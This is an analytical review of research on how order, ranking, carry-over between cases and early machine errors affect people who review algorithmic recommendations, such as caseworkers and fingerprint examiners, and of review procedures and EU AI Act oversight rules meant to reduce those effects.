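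Her belief is correct, so neither anchoring nor misplaced trust explains her decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show in a theoretical paper that this kind of blame can make decisions worse than they would be with no recommendation. Blame is an unlikely explanation for the results of the student experiments, where participants risked only a small bonus, but it is more plausible in a benefits office. Asking caseworkers for a probability as well as a decision would help to detect its effect, provided they don't adjust the probability to justify the decision.

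### Doubts about insufficient adjustment

Rastogi and colleagues base their explanation on a classic theory of anchoring, in which people start from the anchor, adjust away from it and stop as soon as they reach a plausible answer. Since adjustment takes effort, people with less time should stay closer to the anchor.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 participants and found no such effect of time. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two options to let people answer faster, anchoring disappeared. The researchers would discard the current version of the theory but still consider adjustment the most promising basis for a new one.

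Their anchors were more or less random numbers, so the results don't contradict the finding that people rely more on machine advice when they are short of time. But the results do make another explanation more plausible, which is that someone with ten seconds to read ten facts about a student knows less about the student than someone with 25 seconds, and so has better reason to trust the model. The effect of time among the students' assessors was also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points of extra disagreement per additional second.

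### Isolating the effect of order

Researchers can test for an order effect without knowing how much weight the advice deserves. They can randomly assign reviewers to see the machine's prediction before or after the rest of the evidence, and then compare their final judgements. Both groups have the same information by the end, so its value cannot explain a difference between them. All the material should stay on the screen for the final judgement, and participants should know that the order is random so that they don't infer anything from it.

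Suppose an image alone suggests 40% tumour cells, the machine predicts 70%, and the best combined estimate is 64%, as in the earlier example. Experts who see the prediction first settle on 67% on average, and those who see it last settle on 52%, an order effect of 15 points. The first group has moved further towards the machine's prediction, but it is only 3 points from the best estimate, while the second group is 12 points away. An order effect shows that at least one group is misusing the evidence, but we need to know the best weight to give the prediction to find out which.

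Score-first and judgement-first workflows differ in more than order, because only the judgement-first group records a provisional judgement. To isolate order, researchers should ask both groups for an estimate after the first piece of information, or ask neither group until the end. Running both versions would show whether the order effect depends on recording an early estimate.

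## Ranked lists and carry-over from one case to the next

In many offices, the algorithm that scores items also sets the order in which people review them. A fingerprint database returns possible matches with the most similar print first, and a fraud model can put the riskiest applications at the top of a caseworker's queue. Reviewers can therefore infer something about an item from its position before they look at it. Their own earlier decisions and the algorithm's earlier mistakes can also influence their later decisions.

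### Fingerprint examiners and a moved match

An examiner with a fingerprint from a crime scene can search for it in an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity score. The examiner compares the fingerprint with the candidates and decides whether any came from the same finger. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether a candidate's place on the list affects that decision.

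The researchers gave 23 qualified examiners the same 160 marks, all of medium or low quality. Each mark came with a list of candidates, 10 for half of the marks and 20 for the other half, and the examiners believed the lists were part of their normal casework. The researchers prepared five versions of each list. One left out the true match, and the other four placed it at the top, near the top, low down or at the very bottom. Different examiners received different versions. The examiners had to compare every candidate with the mark and decide whether it was an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. They made 55,200 comparisons, of which 1,832 involved the true match.

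| Position of the true match | Share of matches missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Low | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

The differences between positions could be due to chance (p = .336). But examiners spent longest on the match when it was first on the list, and they missed more matches when they compared quickly. Once the researchers accounted for time, position made a difference in quick comparisons (p = .007 for the interaction).

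Their estimates explain why the overall averages look so similar. When examiners worked fast enough to miss half of the matches lower down the list, they missed about 40% of those at the top. The gap closes as comparisons get slower, and then it reverses. When examiners worked slowly enough to miss only 15% of the matches lower down, they missed 21% of those at the top. Dror and Wertheim stress the result for fast comparisons, where examiners are more likely to miss a match if it is lower down. There is no obvious reason for careful examiners to do worse at the top, so the fitted curves may be unreliable.

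There are other reasons for caution. The researchers didn't assign examiners to work quickly or slowly, so the speed of a comparison may reflect the examiner or the mark. They also decided to compare the top position with all the others combined only after seeing the results for time. In a third experiment, they used new prints and varied positions and scores together. Position had no overall effect on missed matches (p = .884) or on time (p = .299), and its interaction with time ran in the opposite direction. That interaction comes from a complicated model and is hard to interpret, but it doesn't confirm the earlier one.

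### False matches near the top

In the first experiment, examiners made 49 false identifications, fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. Dror and Wertheim suspected that 37 of them came from stray clicks, because the examiner had marked more than one candidate on the same list as a match. The errors clustered in the first two positions on the list whether or not those 37 were counted.

A high position may have led examiners to expect a match. But AFIS ranks candidates by similarity, and in this experiment the researchers moved only the true match. The wrong prints near the top were therefore also the ones the system rated most similar to the mark.

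Dror and Wertheim reject this second explanation because some false identifications occurred on lists that contained the true match further down. If similarity were responsible, they argue, such errors would appear only on lists without the match. This argument is weak because an examiner who fails to recognise the true match for a smudged mark can still be misled by the next most similar print. There were also very few such errors. Without the possible stray clicks, none remained on the 20-candidate lists, and the trend on the 10-candidate lists was not significant (p = .10).

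Their second experiment came closer to separating the effect of rank from that of similarity. On some lists, they assigned the prints to ranks and scores at random, so a print near the top was no longer especially similar to the mark. If false identifications still clustered at the top of those lists, rank itself would be the likely cause. Examiners made 31 false identifications in this experiment, again mostly near the top, but that was too few to estimate the effect of position separately for shuffled and unshuffled lists. The analysis combines the two, so it remains unclear whether rank itself contributed to the errors.

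Shuffling made examiners miss more true matches, raising the odds of a miss by almost half (p = .004), and the effect was strongest in quick comparisons. The examiners therefore seem to have used the rank or the score, but the experiment can't show which, because shuffling also cut the average score beside the true match from about 2,900 to 1,500. When the researchers changed only the spread of the scores, making it wider, the number of missed matches did not change significantly (p = .186).

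An examiner can be right to use the rank. Suppose AFIS puts the true match first in 30% of searches and tenth in 1%, and an examiner sees a resemblance that is 100 times as likely if two prints come from the same finger than if they come from different fingers. Bayes' rule then gives a 98% probability of a match for the first candidate and about 50% for the tenth. The examiners in the study could not have known that the researchers had broken the usual link between rank and truth. In real casework, a problem arises later if an examiner lets the rank strengthen her conclusion and an investigator then adds the system's first-place ranking as further evidence, because this counts the rank twice.

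False identifications may be more common in real searches than in this experiment, which drew its candidates from a database of just over 3,000 sets of prints. If one person in a million had a print as similar to the mark as the true match, a search of 3,000 people would almost never find such a lookalike, but a search of 50 million would find about 50. Dror and Wertheim point to the Madrid bombing case, in which a man was mistakenly identified after a search of a huge database turned up his remarkably similar print.

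### How one decision affects the next

A ranked list affects how an examiner sees the candidates for one mark. Order can also matter between unrelated cases. An average application may look better after a weak one, which is a contrast effect. The opposite is assimilation, where the reviewer's judgement moves towards the previous case, so the average application looks worse. A reviewer may also commit the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that chance evens out over a short run. After three approvals in a row, she may feel that a refusal is due.

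Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, illustrate the fallacy with two sequences of 21 coin flips. The sequence people typically imagine has no run longer than two, while the real one contains a run of five heads and a run of five tails.

In a journal article published in 2016, Chen and colleagues found that refugee asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tended to alternate their decisions more than the merits of the cases justified. Asylum judges were less likely to grant a request if they had just granted one, by 0.5 percentage points in the broadest sample and 3.3 in the narrowest. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46* adds that they were even less likely to grant asylum after granting two requests in a row. Umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, according to Big Think. Behavioral Scientist's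 *Does the Gambler's Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making?* gives a figure of 23 points for loan officers under particular conditions.

The effect was stronger among less experienced people and among those who were neither very strict nor very lenient. It was also stronger when successive cases were similar or close together in time, and when people had weaker incentives to be accurate. A caseworker who reviews a queue of similar applications in one afternoon works under several of these conditions.

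A difference of 3.3 percentage points changes much less than 3.3% of decisions. Suppose a caseworker would investigate 20% of applications if each decision were independent, and that she is 3.3 points less likely to investigate just after an investigation than just after a payment. If her overall rate stays at 20%, carry-over changes 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 3.3% of her decisions, or about 1.1%. The share is largest, at about 1.7%, when she investigates half of all applications. Behavioral Scientist gives a similar figure for asylum cases, 1.6%. In an office that reviews 100,000 applications a year, 1.1% would be about 1,100 people whose outcome depended on the decision on the previous application.

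Successive decisions can be linked without bias. An official who can approve only a fixed number of cases has a reason to refuse after several approvals. A new caseworker who doesn't know how common misstatements are should expect more of them after finding five in a row, which is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. Chen and colleagues consider the gambler's fallacy more consistent with their evidence than quotas, learning or a wish to treat all parties fairly, but they can't completely rule out contrast. The two explanations differ on whether the strength of the previous case matters. If contrast is at work, refusing a hopeless application should help the next applicant more than narrowly refusing a borderline one. The gambler's fallacy predicts the same effect after either refusal, because the decision was the same.

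### Admissions reviewers after a run of rejections

Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, looked for carry-over in 26,174 decisions by 117 academics who reviewed applications to a graduate programme at a large American university. They were concerned that a borderline applicant might look strong after a series of weak ones. They call this anchoring on one's own recent decisions, though other researchers call it contrast. They treated the admissions committee's final decisions as the correct ones.

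The researchers trained a classifier on the applicants' details, such as their grades, but not on the order in which reviewers had read the files. Its predictions matched the committee's decisions 98% of the time. The longer a reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the less clearly the classifier's output supported the reviewer's next decision. Mistakes became more common after more than 15 rejections in a row.

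Echterhoff and colleagues measured the bias by correlating the number of decisions since the last acceptance with the next decision. The correlation was −0.25, so reviewers were less likely to accept someone after a long run of rejections, whereas a contrast effect would have made them more likely to.

The correlation could also arise without any carry-over. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts half of all files, a strict one accepts a tenth, and both judge each file independently. If each makes half the decisions, the pooled records will show an acceptance rate of 43% just after an acceptance and 12% after five or more rejections in a row, because most long runs of rejections come from the strict reviewer. Over long sequences, the correlation would be about −0.22, close to the published figure. The real reviewers could also choose the order in which they read files, so neighbouring files may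 have been similar.

The researchers' method for correcting past decisions first estimates the probability that a reviewer was anchored. The estimate rises with the number of decisions since the last acceptance. The algorithm then makes a random draw with that probability. If the draw indicates anchoring and the classifier would accept the applicant, the algorithm changes a rejection to an acceptance. The published formula never changes an acceptance, so the method can't correct the admission of a weak applicant who followed a run of even weaker ones. The method raised agreement with the committee by about 2 points. But replacing some of the reviewers' decisions with those of a classifier that is right 98% of the time would probably raise agreement whether or not anyone was anchored.

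A second method is meant to prevent the problem by choosing which file the reviewer sees next. A neural network learns to predict her decisions from her earlier ones and the classifier's output, and its internal state serves as a measure of anchoring. Another algorithm learns by trial and error which file to show next to keep that measure low.

For ethical reasons, Echterhoff and colleagues tested reordering on product reviews rather than real applicants. Ninety online workers read customers' reviews and said whether they were interested in each product. Their answers matched the customer's star rating about 7 points more often when the algorithm chose the order than when the order was random. Alternating strong and weak reviews gained 3 points. These gains are hard to interpret, because people can reasonably have no interest in a book that somebody else loved. Only some of the workers saw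 more than one ordering, so differences between workers may also have contributed.

### The same machine errors, early or late

Reviewers also form an opinion of the algorithm as they work through cases, so researchers in several experiments have shown people the same correct and incorrect outputs in different orders.

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed participants 40 pictures of insects and other arthropods, each labelled by a simulated classifier. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system after every five pictures. The analysis covers 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology at university.

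Participants with training in entomology reported much higher average trust in the system when the correct labels came first. Much of that gap would appear even if people judged the system perfectly. Someone who reported the share of correct labels so far would average 80% over the eight ratings if the correct labels came first and 17% if the wrong ones did. Participants' final estimates of accuracy are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 labels. Trained participants who had seen the correct labels first still gave higher estimates, which is a primacy effect. Of the 27 who had seen the errors first, only 8 said their trust had risen. One noticed the improvement but had already decided that the early misidentifications "were too scandalous".

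The order made no significant difference to the novices' trust, and they overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders. Novices can't tell when a metalmark butterfly has been mislabelled as a brown argus, so seeing such an error early doesn't lower their trust. New caseworkers may also be slow to lose trust in a poor model because they don't recognise its mistakes.

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, measured performance as well as beliefs. Their 110 student participants used a video-search system to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The system recognised some foods and actions well and others badly. Students who began with rules it handled well made more mistakes overall than those who began with rules it handled badly, but the latter group underestimated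 how well it recognised the things it was good at. Each effect accounted for about 6% of the variation between people, and explanations of the system's output did not remove either effect.

The researchers attribute the extra mistakes to overreliance after a good start. This explanation is plausible, but the order of the rules also determined when students met the hard part of the task. Those who started with the system's weak points may have learned early to watch the videos themselves and kept doing so.

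Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions held two days apart. Participants searched for a house that met a list of requirements and could ask a system for a suggestion. Within a session, the system's advice was either always right or always wrong, and the researchers assigned each person to one of the eight possible sequences.

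They conclude that first impressions matter, partly because people who got good advice only in the first session reported more trust on average than people who got it only in the last. This comparison has the same weakness as the average ratings for the insect labels, because people who get good advice first have a reason to trust the system from the beginning, while the others have no reason to until the last session.

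A fairer test is whether people asked for a suggestion at the start of the third session, before they could know whether that session's advice would be good. This table pools the published figures by what people had experienced up to that point.

| Advice in sessions one and two | Asked the system at the start of session three |
|---|---|
| Wrong, then wrong | 48% |
| Wrong, then right | 65% |
| Right, then wrong | 58% |
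| Right, then right | 75% |

Each row had only about 50 people, so the gap between 65% and 58% could easily be chance. If anything, the more recent session had slightly more influence than the first. People also checked the suggestions they received, submitting 62% of those they opened in sessions with right advice and 15% in sessions with wrong advice.

The largest and most recent of these studies found little effect of order. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with a total of 713 participants. Participants saw blurred photographs in which a supposed AI system had drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 60% of the 40 boxes were right, and the errors came mostly early, mostly late or evenly throughout, depending on the condition.

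On difficult images, participants who saw most of the system's errors early drew boxes that overlapped with its wrong boxes by 19% on average, compared with 24% in each of the other two groups. Someone who always found the face would have had an overlap of about 12%, because half of the wrong boxes covered part of the face. The order of the errors did not affect participants' ratings of the system's accuracy or trustworthiness.

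The second experiment is a cleaner test of later reliance. The system was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in the first session. Participants then heard that it had been updated, and all completed the same second session. Their boxes overlapped with the system's by 63%, 62% and 61%, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly either. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update. Participants may also have had little need to rely on the system because they could usually find the face themselves. A caseworker can't check a risk score by looking at it, so early errors may influence her for longer.

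### When early errors are good evidence

A reviewer who trusts a machine less after early errors is often reasoning well. Suppose she starts with no idea how accurate it is and considers every level of accuracy equally likely. If its accuracy is constant and each case is independent, Bayes' rule gives the following estimate of the chance that its next answer will be right:

(right answers so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2)

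After five errors in a row, the estimate is 1/7, or 14%, so she should mostly rely on her own judgement. After 19 right answers and 21 wrong ones, it is 20/42, or 48%, regardless of their order. Low trust at the beginning is therefore reasonable, but it should not last through a long run of good answers. The trained participants who saw the insect labels did not meet this standard, because their final estimates still depended on the order.

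Older errors should count for less if the machine may have changed. A caseworker who learns that the office has replaced its model has good reason to restart her estimate of its accuracy, much as the participants in the face experiment seem to have done. She should also ask whether the early cases were typical. Suppose one application in ten has handwritten documents, and a model is right on 70% of those and 95% of the rest, or 92.5% overall. If her first ten files are all handwritten and the model gets three wrong, the formula gives 67%. That is a reasonable estimate for more handwritten files but much too low for the others.

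A bad start can also stop a reviewer from gathering the evidence that would correct her low opinion of the system. In the house-hunting experiment, fewer than half of the people who had received two sessions of bad advice asked for a suggestion at the start of the third. Each decision not to ask may be sensible, since asking takes time and the earlier advice was bad, but people who never ask again can't find out if the advice has improved, so their low opinion lasts however good the system becomes.

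Caseworkers are also more likely to learn of the model's false alarms than of its misses. A caseworker who investigates a high-scoring application and finds nothing wrong sees that the model made a mistake, but if she pays a misstated application that the model scored low, she may never find out. After a few early false alarms, she could conclude that the model flags too many applications, even if its misses outnumber its false alarms.

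## Review procedures that reduce these effects

An office can choose which papers a caseworker sees, when the score appears and who makes the final decision, but not which of the model's errors she sees first. Most of the procedures below have some supporting evidence, but few researchers have tested them on people who review machine recommendations for a living.

### Examining the evidence before the suspect

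A fingerprint examiner who has already seen the suspect's print may find matching features in a smudged crime-scene mark that she would otherwise have missed or interpreted differently. Under sequential unmasking, which forensic scientists proposed in 2008, she examines and documents the mark before she sees the suspect's print. She can change her notes afterwards as often as she likes, provided she records the changes.

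*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) objects that recording a biased change makes it visible but no less biased. Its version, linear sequential unmasking, also limits revision. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any. Alternatively, the examiner rates her confidence in each feature before she sees the suspect's print. She can then revise tentative features fairly freely, but she can change one she was sure of only after a colleague's blind review, or not at all. If many of her ratings are low, several examiners analyse the mark independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the print.

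Dror and colleagues propose this but report no test of it. According to Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025), the FBI Laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because an official inquiry found circular reasoning behind the mistaken identification in the Madrid bombing case.

An expanded version covers other kinds of expert work. In it, experts never see irrelevant information, and they start with whatever is most relevant, most objective and least likely to bias them. For example, a detective would watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, presents a worksheet for this. Analysts list their sources of information, note when they considered each one and rate it on the three criteria.

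The criteria can conflict when, for example, a risk score is highly relevant to an application but also highly likely to bias the person reading it. The ratings alone don't determine where such a score belongs in the order. Somebody also has to read the file to sort it, which takes time and exposes that person to everything in it. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a literature review, says it remains unclear how investigators could apply the method at a crime scene.

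### Delaying information or leaving it out

In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested whether delaying irrelevant information is enough. They gave 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, the case of a man convicted of rape. Participants scored him on four checklist items about his age and criminal record, and learned that the correct result was a below-average risk of reoffending. They then said whether their own assessment would match that result. Some also read, either before or after scoring, details that the checklist doesn't use, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

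| When participants read the extra details | Scored the checklist correctly | Departed from its result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81% | 48% |
| Before scoring | 68% | 76% |
| After scoring | 77% | 72% |

Almost everyone who departed from the result rated the risk higher. Omitting the details clearly changed the final assessments, but delaying them had almost no effect.

Delaying the details may still have protected the scoring. Participants who had not yet read them got the checklist right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for those who had. This gap would be fairly unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.03), but the researchers had not planned the comparison, and the shorter text may have made the relevant facts easier to find. If the effect is real, it fits the experiments on judgement-first review, where a late score did not affect the provisional judgement but could still influence the final decision.

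Critics replied that the expanded method excludes irrelevant information instead of delaying it, and that real experts would not learn the correct checklist result before making their assessment. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) respond in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that psychologists who assess offenders often have no clear rule about what is relevant, so full exclusion may be impossible. They accept that their study tested only one part of the method and that its participants were laypeople.

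An office that reviews benefit applications has the same difficulty. It can easily remove a colleague's speculative note from the file, but it can't treat an informative risk score as irrelevant.

### Hidden scores and shuffled lists

Hiding the score prevents both anchoring and automation bias, because the reviewer has nothing to anchor on or defer to. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* shows that even random scores can bias reviewers. Participants compared an unknown criminal's face with three candidates, and they thought a candidate looked more like the criminal if the system had supposedly found a greater similarity. All the candidates were presumably innocent, yet 74% of participants identified one of them as the criminal. That figure doesn't show how many mistakes the scores caused, since people may also pick the wrong face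 without seeing scores.

Hiding a genuine score deprives reviewers of information. In the earlier example, the score raised the estimated risk of a misstatement from 27% to 60%. DWP can hide its score from staff because it has already used the score to select the cases for review. An office that hasn't already used the score in this way would get no benefit from the model if it hid the score.

Shuffling a candidate list removes the influence of rank, but it can waste time. Suppose a list of 20 candidates always contains the true match, which is at the top in 70% of searches and equally likely to be in any other position in the rest. An examiner who stops at the match makes 4 comparisons on average with the ranked list and 10.5 with a shuffled one. If the laboratory requires her to compare all 20, shuffling adds no time, but she still loses the evidence in the ranking. The examiners in Dror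 and Wertheim's study missed more true matches when the lists were shuffled.

A compromise is for the laboratory to shuffle the list, have the examiner judge each print on its own merits and record how closely it resembles the mark, and only then use the system's ranking.

Randomizing the order of a queue of unrelated applications ensures that no type of applicant regularly comes after a particular type of case, but one decision can still affect the next. The reordering algorithm that Echterhoff and colleagues tested is meant to reduce that effect, but the evidence for it is weak.

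### One judgement at the end

Recency effects appear most reliably when people give a judgement after every item, so an office could ask the caseworker for a single judgement once she has read everything. This costs nothing to introduce. However, it removes the record of how her view developed, which a supervisor might need when an applicant appeals, and it won't help if she privately forms a firm opinion early in the file.

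Luan, Schooler and Tan (2019), in *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, propose showing people one cue at a time and having them adjust their estimate after each, because combining many cues at once is hard. They tested the idea on jewellers estimating the price of diamonds and car salespeople estimating fuel economy. A method like this could make estimates more accurate on average but still leave them dependent on the order of the cues, so an office has to decide whether inaccuracy or order dependence is the worse problem.

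For important cases, two caseworkers could read the file in opposite orders and average their estimates. In the belief-adjustment example, the two orders gave 32% and 68%, which average to 50%, the correct answer under Bayes' rule. The average is exactly right only because the two documents were equally strong. The office also has to pay for two readings of each file.

### Passing the case to someone else

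Barry Staw and Jerry Ross recommended that organisations replace decision makers partway through a project, or have different people make the initial and later decisions. They also recommended reassuring managers that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, so that stopping would feel less threatening.

Dunegan and colleagues tested both recommendations on 123 employees of an engineering firm, all with managerial experience. Participants imagined running a division that had set aside $100,000 to win a sale and had spent $60,000 of it when a competitor pulled ahead. They could stop, or spend the remaining $40,000 for a 20% chance of getting the $100,000 back. Continuing cost $40,000 and had an expected return of $20,000, so stopping was the better choice. The table shows the share who continued.

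| Who had approved the spending | Told that the judgement was good | Told that the judgement was poor |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 68% | 31% |
| A predecessor | 39% | 50% |

Reassigning the decision helped only when participants heard that the original judgement had been good. Responsible managers who received this feedback were the most willing to continue. Across both kinds of feedback, 50% of those responsible for the original decision and 45% of the others continued, a small difference. Dunegan and colleagues conclude that organisations should keep the original decision maker and describe disappointing results in negative terms.

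That advice goes further than the evidence. The experiment changed both the feedback and the wording of the options. People who heard praise chose between saving and risking $40,000, while people who heard criticism chose between accepting a $60,000 loss and risking a larger one. A harsh policy would also have side effects in a benefits office, where fear of blame can make caseworkers follow a recommendation they don't believe. And because everyone had spent the same $60,000, the experiment tested the effect of responsibility, not whether reassignment reduces a sunk cost effect.

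Reassignment also takes time. Reopening a file saved an expected three hours in the earlier example, but a colleague who started afresh might use up all three. If he works from the first reviewer's notes instead, he may be reluctant to waste her effort, as people were in Olivola's experiments. The office could give him her notes on the documents but withhold her verdict and the time log until he has formed a view. Until then, he would lack some useful evidence, because a careful colleague's verdict is informative.

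### Stopping rules and separate roles

A stopping rule set before work begins takes the decision away from someone who has already invested in the case. An office might require caseworkers to stop searching when the chance of success in the next hour falls below 20%, or require a second review of any cleared file with a score above a certain level, however long the first review took.

The case for such rules here rests on reasoning rather than experiments, and a crude rule could easily do harm. A one-hour limit on every search would rightly end the search in the earlier table that may be hopeless, but it would also stop the caseworker who is reading the four batches of papers just as her chance of success rose. A good rule therefore depends on the kind of search, and the office needs records of past searches to write one.

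A stronger safeguard is to have one person build the file and another decide the case, so that the decision maker has put no work into gathering the evidence. Dror recommends a similar separation, which he calls compartmentalisation, to contain bias from irrelevant context. Someone who collects fingerprints at a crime scene learns a lot about the crime, so a colleague who knows none of it should compare the prints. A judge who rules that evidence is inadmissible has already seen it, so a different judge should hear the case.

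Dror argues for separating the person who builds the file from the decision maker but does not test this, and it is a further inference that separation would reduce sunk cost effects. Separation can also introduce new order effects, because whoever builds the file chooses what goes on top. The decision maker may also not notice what the file leaves out. For example, a caseworker who has spoken to the landlord knows how hesitant he sounded, but may not write it down.

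### Combining independent judgements

An office can collect a caseworker's judgement and the algorithm's score separately and combine them by a fixed rule, instead of asking her to revise her view. She never sees the score, so its timing can't influence her, and she doesn't have to abandon her work. The order of documents in the file can still affect her judgement.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a simple rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. If the person and the machine agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers compared this rule with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, which contain over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. They simulated the rule by pairing people who had judged the same case without help.

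The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The gain was 8 points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 points for the most accurate third. Where the AI also explained its advice, the rule was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and did little better than guessing.

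The advantage came from cases where the machine was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the correct advice adopted it in only 34% of these cases, while an independent second person agreed with the machine in 71%. The rule did worse when the machine was wrong and the first person was right. People who saw the wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the machine's answer only 47% of the time, as people often make mistakes on the same cases that machines do.

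If everyone's errors were independent, two people who are each right with probability h and a machine that is right with probability m would have an accuracy of

hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. The table applies this formula to caseworkers who are right 80% of the time and shows what would happen if people resolved disagreements at the rates Berger and colleagues found.

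| Machine's accuracy | Caseworker sees advice and may revise | Second person decides | Second person decides, all errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.5% | 88.5% | 92.8% |
| 70% | 80.0% | 77.2% | 86.4% |

At the observed rates, the second person improves on advice only if the machine is right more than about 78% of the time. With the weaker machine, the procedure is less accurate than one caseworker working alone. The AI in the researchers' datasets was right 77% of the time on average, but the people were often less accurate than the caseworkers in this example, which made the rule more attractive.

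The main drawback is the extra labour, since 22% to 49% of cases across the ten datasets needed a second person. Using one of the least accurate people to break ties also gave worse results than AI advice. Unlike the people in the simulation, a second caseworker in a real office would know that every case she receives is disputed, unless the office mixes in some that are not.

An office that knows how accurate its caseworkers and its model are could use a calculation, instead of a second person, to combine a caseworker's judgement with the model's score. A computer can multiply the likelihood ratios of the judgement and the score without asking the caseworker to reconsider, but it will count some evidence twice if the caseworker and the model relied on the same documents.

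### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, left the final decision to the person but showed the algorithm's advice selectively. Participants first estimated the risk that a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release. A second algorithm, trained on 6,250 earlier human predictions, then predicted whether the risk model's estimate was likely to be more accurate than theirs. Participants saw the model's estimate only if it was, and could then revise their own.

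In the experiment, 1,096 online participants each judged 50 defendants. The score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. For false alarms and misses, any prediction above 30% counts as high risk.

| Advice shown | Score | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| On every case | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
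| When the algorithm expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |

Selective advice scored best of the four, and participants saw the model's figure in only 37% of cases. However, it scored only slightly better than constant advice, and the risk model scored about 0.80 on its own. Selective advice also led to more misses. At the 30% cut-off, constant advice would be better if a miss did more than roughly three to four times the harm of a false alarm.

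On average, people moved 81% of the way towards the advice when it was selective, compared with 32% when it appeared on every case. Part of this difference may be sensible, since selective advice also tells people that their answer is probably wrong. But they still moved 77% of the way when advice appeared on random cases, so rarity itself may increase its influence. That would be dangerous if the system chose the wrong cases, and it was right about when to show or withhold advice only 74% of the time. A caseworker might also take the absence of advice as confirmation that her answer is right.

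Participants who always saw the model's figure almost stopped predicting a risk of zero, which the model never predicted. This was another drawback of constant advice, because people were unusually accurate when they predicted zero. Participants who received selective advice kept making that prediction.

*Judge first, then ask*, a training page, describes a 2026 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which systems that learned whether to show full advice, partial advice or none did better than fixed support. To train such a system, an office needs its reviewers' unaided answers and the true outcomes. In benefit cases, it may never learn whether it should have paid the applications it did.

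### Where the remedies conflict

Recording a provisional judgement before seeing the score keeps the score from influencing it, but also gives the caseworker a position to defend. Selective advice requires such a record, and linear sequential unmasking is designed to make the record hard to change. If a caseworker can't revise a confident judgement, she can't use a correct score to fix it when it is wrong.

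The restriction makes more sense for fingerprints because the suspect's print should not change what the examiner sees in the mark. A risk score, however, is evidence about the question the caseworker has to answer. An office could therefore restrict changes to her description of the documents but not to her conclusion. For example, if she recorded that the bank statement shows an undeclared monthly payment of £400, she might need a reason to delete that entry later, but remain free to change her mind about whether the application is misstated.

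The low uptake of correct advice in Berger and colleagues' datasets looks like commitment to a first answer, but people may also have distrusted the machine or found its answer unconvincing, so it is uncertain how much commitment matters. If commitment is the main problem, it might help to ask for a probability instead of a verdict, or to have someone else make the final decision. If distrust is the problem, neither change would do much, and the office should show staff how accurate the model has been.

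Asking for a judgement both before and after the score also makes the review step-by-step, which can increase recency effects. Independent aggregation avoids the conflict because nobody has to revise a judgement. If an office can't provide a second reader for a quarter or more of its cases, the choice depends on whether it has more reason to fear a weak model leading staff to abandon correct judgements or staff ignoring a strong model.

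### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of possible automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits.

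These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. The starting date for Annex III systems, originally 2 August 2026, is now 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not prescribe an order of review, so a provider may show the score before, during or after the caseworker's own assessment. The FBI Laboratory's linear approach does set an order, but it applies to fingerprint comparison. Article 14 comes closest to prescribing a procedure in its rule for remote biometric identification, which requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. Both people start from the machine's proposed match, so the rule gives less protection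 than two judgements made without seeing that match.

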